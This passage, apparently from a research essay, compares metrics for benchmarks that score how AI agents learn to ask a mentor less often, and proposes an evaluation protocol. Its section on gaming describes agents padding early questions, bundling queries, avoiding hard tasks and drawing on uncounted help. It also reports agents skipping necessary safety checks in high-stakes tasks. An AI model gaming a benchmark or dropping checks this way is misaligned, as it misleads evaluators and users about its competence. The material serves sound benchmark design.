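The *learner* is the improving agent from the earlier example, and the *overconfident agent* is the stagnant one. Both query on 30% of early steps and 5% of late ones, but the learner ends with 9.5 errors per 1,000 steps and the overconfident agent with 95. The *silent agent* never asks and never learns, so its error rate stays at about 108 per 1,000 steps.

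The *padding agent* has the learner's abilities but queries on 90% of early steps: all 300 unfamiliar ones and 600 of the 700 familiar ones. Without querying, it would be wrong on only 4% of familiar steps, so each query there avoids an average penalty of 0.4 but incurs a penalty of 1. It learns nothing from the 600 extra answers, and in the late stage it behaves exactly like the learner.

| Agent | Queries (early / late) | Errors (early / late) | True reward |
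|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 300 / 450 | 28 / 85.5 | 8,865 |
| Padding | 900 / 450 | 4 / 85.5 | 9,105 |
| Overconfident | 300 / 450 | 28 / 855 | 1,170 |
| Silent | 0 / 0 | 108 / 972 | −800 |

With these weights on queries and errors, a sound score should rank the agents in the table's order. The padding agent makes 24 fewer errors than the learner but uses 600 more queries. The silent agent uses 750 fewer queries than the overconfident agent but makes 197 more errors.

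Three of the scores need further assumptions. The budget area uses caps of 0, 750 and 1,500 queries and interpolates linearly between them. An agent asks as usual until it reaches the cap, then acts alone. At a cap of 0, no agent learns and all four earn −800. At a cap of 750, the padding agent runs out of queries around step 833. If it has learned as much as the learner by then, it earns about 7,725.

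The equal-error query rate uses a fixed error rate of 4%. If the learner and the padding agent never asked, they would be wrong on about 2.3% of late steps, so they need no queries to stay below 4%. The floor for the last score is an average true reward of 0.7 per step.

| Score | Learner | Padding | Overconfident | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted total (higher is better) | 8,115 | 7,755 | 420 | −800 |
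| Budget area (higher) | 6,450 | 5,940 | 680 | −800 |
| Growth exponent, 1,000 to 10,000 steps (lower) | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.40 | Undefined |
| Equal-error query rate (lower) | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Decay with a floor (higher) | 25 points | 85 points | Not counted | Not counted |

#### Where the rankings go wrong

The growth exponent does worst. It ranks the padding agent above the learner and doesn't distinguish the learner from the overconfident agent. It is undefined for the silent agent because zero has no logarithm. Adding one query to every count would avoid this problem but give the silent agent an exponent of 0, the best of the four.

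Other measures have the same weakness. Grynets (2026) tested an agent that converts database code and found that an agent that does nothing performs well on metrics that reward silence (*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*). *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) computes an autonomy score from an agent's interactions but cautions against reading it as a measure of how well the agent decides.

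Decay with a floor excludes the two agents that act badly, but it gives the padding agent more than three times the learner's score. A high starting rate can inflate the fall even when nobody is gaming the test. *ARMADA*'s intervention rate fell further than Sirius's, but it also started higher because of how the system rewinds robots. Subtracting a penalty for each query from the reward before applying the floor would help. In the early stage, the padding agent's net reward is only 0.06 per step and the learner's is 0.42, so a floor of 0.4 would exclude the padding agent. But that floor depends on the size of the penalty, so it brings back the problem of choosing one.

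The equal-error query rate distinguishes competence from overconfidence, but it gives the learner and the padding agent the same score. The equal scores are reasonable if the aim is to measure how much help each agent needs now, since both need the same amount by the late stage. However, the rate doesn't count the 600 queries that a mentor has already answered.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) shows why this score needs tests at several thresholds, where the threshold is the number of failures an agent may have before it calls for help. When the agent had to craft a stone pickaxe, raising the threshold from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%, but success dropped sharply beyond three. On the easier wooden sword task, success stayed at 100% up to a threshold of five.

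The adjusted total and the budget area rank all four agents correctly, but only with suitable penalties per query and suitable caps, respectively. If the highest cap were above about 4,700 queries, the padding agent would overtake the learner on budget area, because that score doesn't penalize queries within a cap and the padding agent earns slightly more true reward at every high cap.

A deeper problem is that decay measures how much an agent's querying changed during the test, so an agent that starts out competent scores poorly. Suppose a fifth agent performs from the first step as well as the learner does in the late stage. It makes 500 queries and 95 errors, for an adjusted total of 8,550, the highest of all. But its query rate never falls, so it gets 0 points for decay and a growth exponent of 1, which ranks it below the overconfident agent.

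### Choosing the price of a query

The adjusted total depends on how many queries the evaluator treats as equal to one error. Above 25, the padding agent rightly beats the learner, because checking familiar steps is then worth the extra queries. Below about 3.8, the silent agent beats the overconfident one. The ranking is correct for the weight the evaluator chooses, but it can be wrong for the agent's users if they weigh errors differently.

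Plaut and colleagues treat regret and queries separately because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, likewise do not fix a penalty for queries, because the right value depends on the domain.

A benchmark can sometimes rank agents even if it keeps the objectives separate. The learner makes as many queries as the overconfident agent and far fewer errors, so it is better whatever weight errors are given relative to queries. The benchmark needs to choose a weight only when one agent makes fewer queries and the other makes fewer errors, as with the learner and the padding agent.

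### Does decay add anything to a total?

A total may hide learning. Suppose a *steady agent* makes 75 queries and 11.35 errors in every 1,000 steps. Over the whole run, it makes as many queries and errors as the learner, so its adjusted total is also 8,115. But in the last 1,000 steps, the learner scores 855 after the deduction for its queries, while the steady agent scores about 812. If both continue at these rates for another 100,000 steps, the learner will score about 4,350 more. The learner's falling query rate suggests this difference, which the equal totals don't show.

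But an evaluator could also find the difference without measuring decay. A longer test would widen the learner's lead, since every late step adds to it. The adjusted total for the last 1,000 steps would show the difference without a longer test. This late total also works well for the other agents, with 855 for the agent that arrives competent, 0 for the overconfident agent and −80 for the silent one. Like the equal-error query rate, it gives the padding agent the same score as the learner.

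A total rewards learning only if it covers enough steps. After 1,000 steps, the learner and the overconfident agent both have an adjusted total of 420, because their errors haven't yet diverged.

Decay is still useful for forecasting performance and measuring the ability to learn, which a late total can't do. If two agents have the same late total, but one agent's query rate has levelled off and the other's is still falling with no rise in errors, the second may do better in a longer deployment. A late total also can't distinguish an agent that learned a company's rules from one whose developers supplied them in advance, and only the first is likely to cope when the rules change.

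### How agents could game the score

Once developers train agents to score well on a benchmark, the agents may learn to lower their query rate without becoming more competent.

#### Needless early questions

An agent that pads its early work with extra questions makes the later decline look steeper, even if it doesn't improve at all.

A large enough penalty for each query removes the incentive to pad. An evaluator can also measure the fall from a common starting point, such as the share of early steps that involve something the agent can't know. With a starting point of 30%, the learner and the padding agent would both have fallen by 25 points. An evaluator can also score the precision of the questions, as Trinh and colleagues do in Ask-F1. The padding agent's early precision would be low, because only a third of its early questions concern unfamiliar steps.

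The last two remedies require someone to know in advance which questions are useful, which is hard because a question unrelated to the current task may help with a later one. Wu and colleagues can give credit for such questions because they wrote each hidden preference and tied it to a later test. Nobody has a list like that for real work, and a strict precision score would discourage sensible exploration.

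#### Bundling several questions into one

An agent could also lower its query rate by putting several questions into one message. If it asks 300 questions one at a time in the first 1,000 steps, and 300 in messages of six in a later 1,000 steps, its query rate falls from 30% to 5% even though the mentor answers just as many questions.

Benchmarks can limit what one query returns, as HiL-Bench does. *StarBench* (2025), which tests agents on battles in a role-playing game, allows one question before each battle and returns a single short hint. For open-ended questions, a judge could count the separate answers in each reply and penalize the agent for each one.

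Bundling can also help a human mentor, who may prefer one interruption with six questions to six interruptions, but a penalty per answer gives the agent no credit for that. Counting answers also doesn't measure the mentor's effort. "Is this proof correct?" takes one word to answer but may require a day's work. With human mentors, an evaluator can record the time spent on replies as well as the number of interruptions, though some people answer faster than others.

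#### Avoiding hard cases

An agent that keeps to familiar work rarely needs help. If the learner dropped the 50 unfamiliar steps in each late stretch of 1,000, its query rate would fall from 5% to zero and its unqueried error rate would stay at 1%. If a dropped step scores zero, the adjusted total wouldn't change either, because a query on that step would have subtracted 1 and the right action would have added 1.

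Agents that avoid difficult tasks could also have high success rates. In *How²* (2025), a study of agents that ask how to carry out crafting tasks, most agents succeeded close to 90% of the time when they asked a single question. Agents succeeded far less often when they asked more than one, probably because harder tasks prompt more questions.

To prevent this, the evaluator can set the order of the tasks and count each unfinished task as an error. In the example, dropping a step would then lose 9, so asking is clearly better. Within a task, steering towards easy situations is harder to prevent, because the agent's own actions determine what it meets next. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state, which penalizes the agent for avoiding good outcomes. Both methods can also penalize caution that people would want, such as refusing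 a task that is too dangerous to attempt.

#### Getting the answers elsewhere

An agent can also get help from a source that the benchmark doesn't count, such as the automated helpers in UniIntervene++. The agent's own memory is a more legitimate source, but a stored answer may not fit the new situation. In *How²*, memory supplied more than two-thirds of the answers, yet episodes that used it weren't necessarily more successful, with success rates between 38% and 56%. An evaluator should therefore record where each answer came from and whether the agent then succeeded.

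### A protocol

The following protocol suits simulations and other settings where errors do no lasting harm. The sizes are based on the learner and the overconfident agent, so they should be checked in a pilot test for other agents.

1. **Tasks.** The evaluator writes one sequence of tasks for all agents, with questions that recur and new ones throughout, and records how many gaps each stage contains. The mentor remains available at all times. A sample of the mentor's answers goes to an independent check.
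2. **Prices.** Before the test, the evaluator fixes three values for an error, such as 3, 10 and 30 queries. In the example, the learner beats the overconfident agent at all three. The padding agent overtakes the learner at 30, and the silent agent overtakes the overconfident one at 3.
3. **Horizons.** Each agent completes ten runs of 1,000 steps, three of 10,000 and, if possible, one of 100,000, with its memory cleared before each run. It learns the length of the run in advance only if it would know this in real use. For agents whose tasks take hours, a step can be a whole task, with horizons of 100 and 1,000.
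4. **Audits.** The evaluator audits 6% of unqueried steps at random and doesn't show the agent the results. The ten short runs give about 420 early audits, enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 4% to 1%. The late stage of each 10,000-step run gives about 510. With a human mentor, this more than doubles the late workload, from 50 answers per 1,000 steps to about 107. If the simulation already contains the right answers, the evaluator can check every step instead.
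5. **Shifts.** The evaluator saves copies of the agent late in a run and tests each copy on one change, so that the tests don't affect the main run. One change makes some learned answers wrong, one is superficial, and one raises the stakes.
6. **No mentor.** Another copy works for 1,000 steps without access to the mentor. The learner would make about 23 errors and the overconfident agent about 108, whatever their thresholds for asking. This tests what an agent has learned but not whether it knows when to ask.
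7. **Baselines.** The same tests include an agent that never asks, one that always asks, and one that asks at random as often as the agent under test.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows why a benchmark should also vary the stakes of its tasks. The researchers had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agents wrote notes about this for later sessions. In simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, both did so in under 1%. A decay score based only on the chores would have counted the missing questions as progress. Reading the notes can't replace the high-stakes test, because Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded didn't consistently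 predict unsafe actions.

The evaluator would then report these quantities, with 95% intervals:

| Quantity | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| True reward and number of queries, listed separately for each stage | Whether a ranking depends on the price of a query |
| Adjusted total at each price, for the whole run and the last 1,000 steps | Learning that pays off, and learning that a total over the whole run hides |
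| Growth exponent between each pair of neighbouring horizons | A query rate that has levelled off |
| Audited error rate on unqueried steps, early and late | Overconfidence, or a higher threshold for asking |
| Share of early questions that address a real gap | Needless early questions |
| Answers per query, and answers from memory or other helpers | Bundling, and help from uncounted sources |
| Share of tasks declined or unfinished | Avoidance of hard cases |
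| Queries in the first 50 steps after each shift, and errors before the first query | Failure to notice a change, or noticing it too late |
| Errors without the mentor, for an early and a late copy on the same tasks | Whether the agent has learned or the tasks have become easier |
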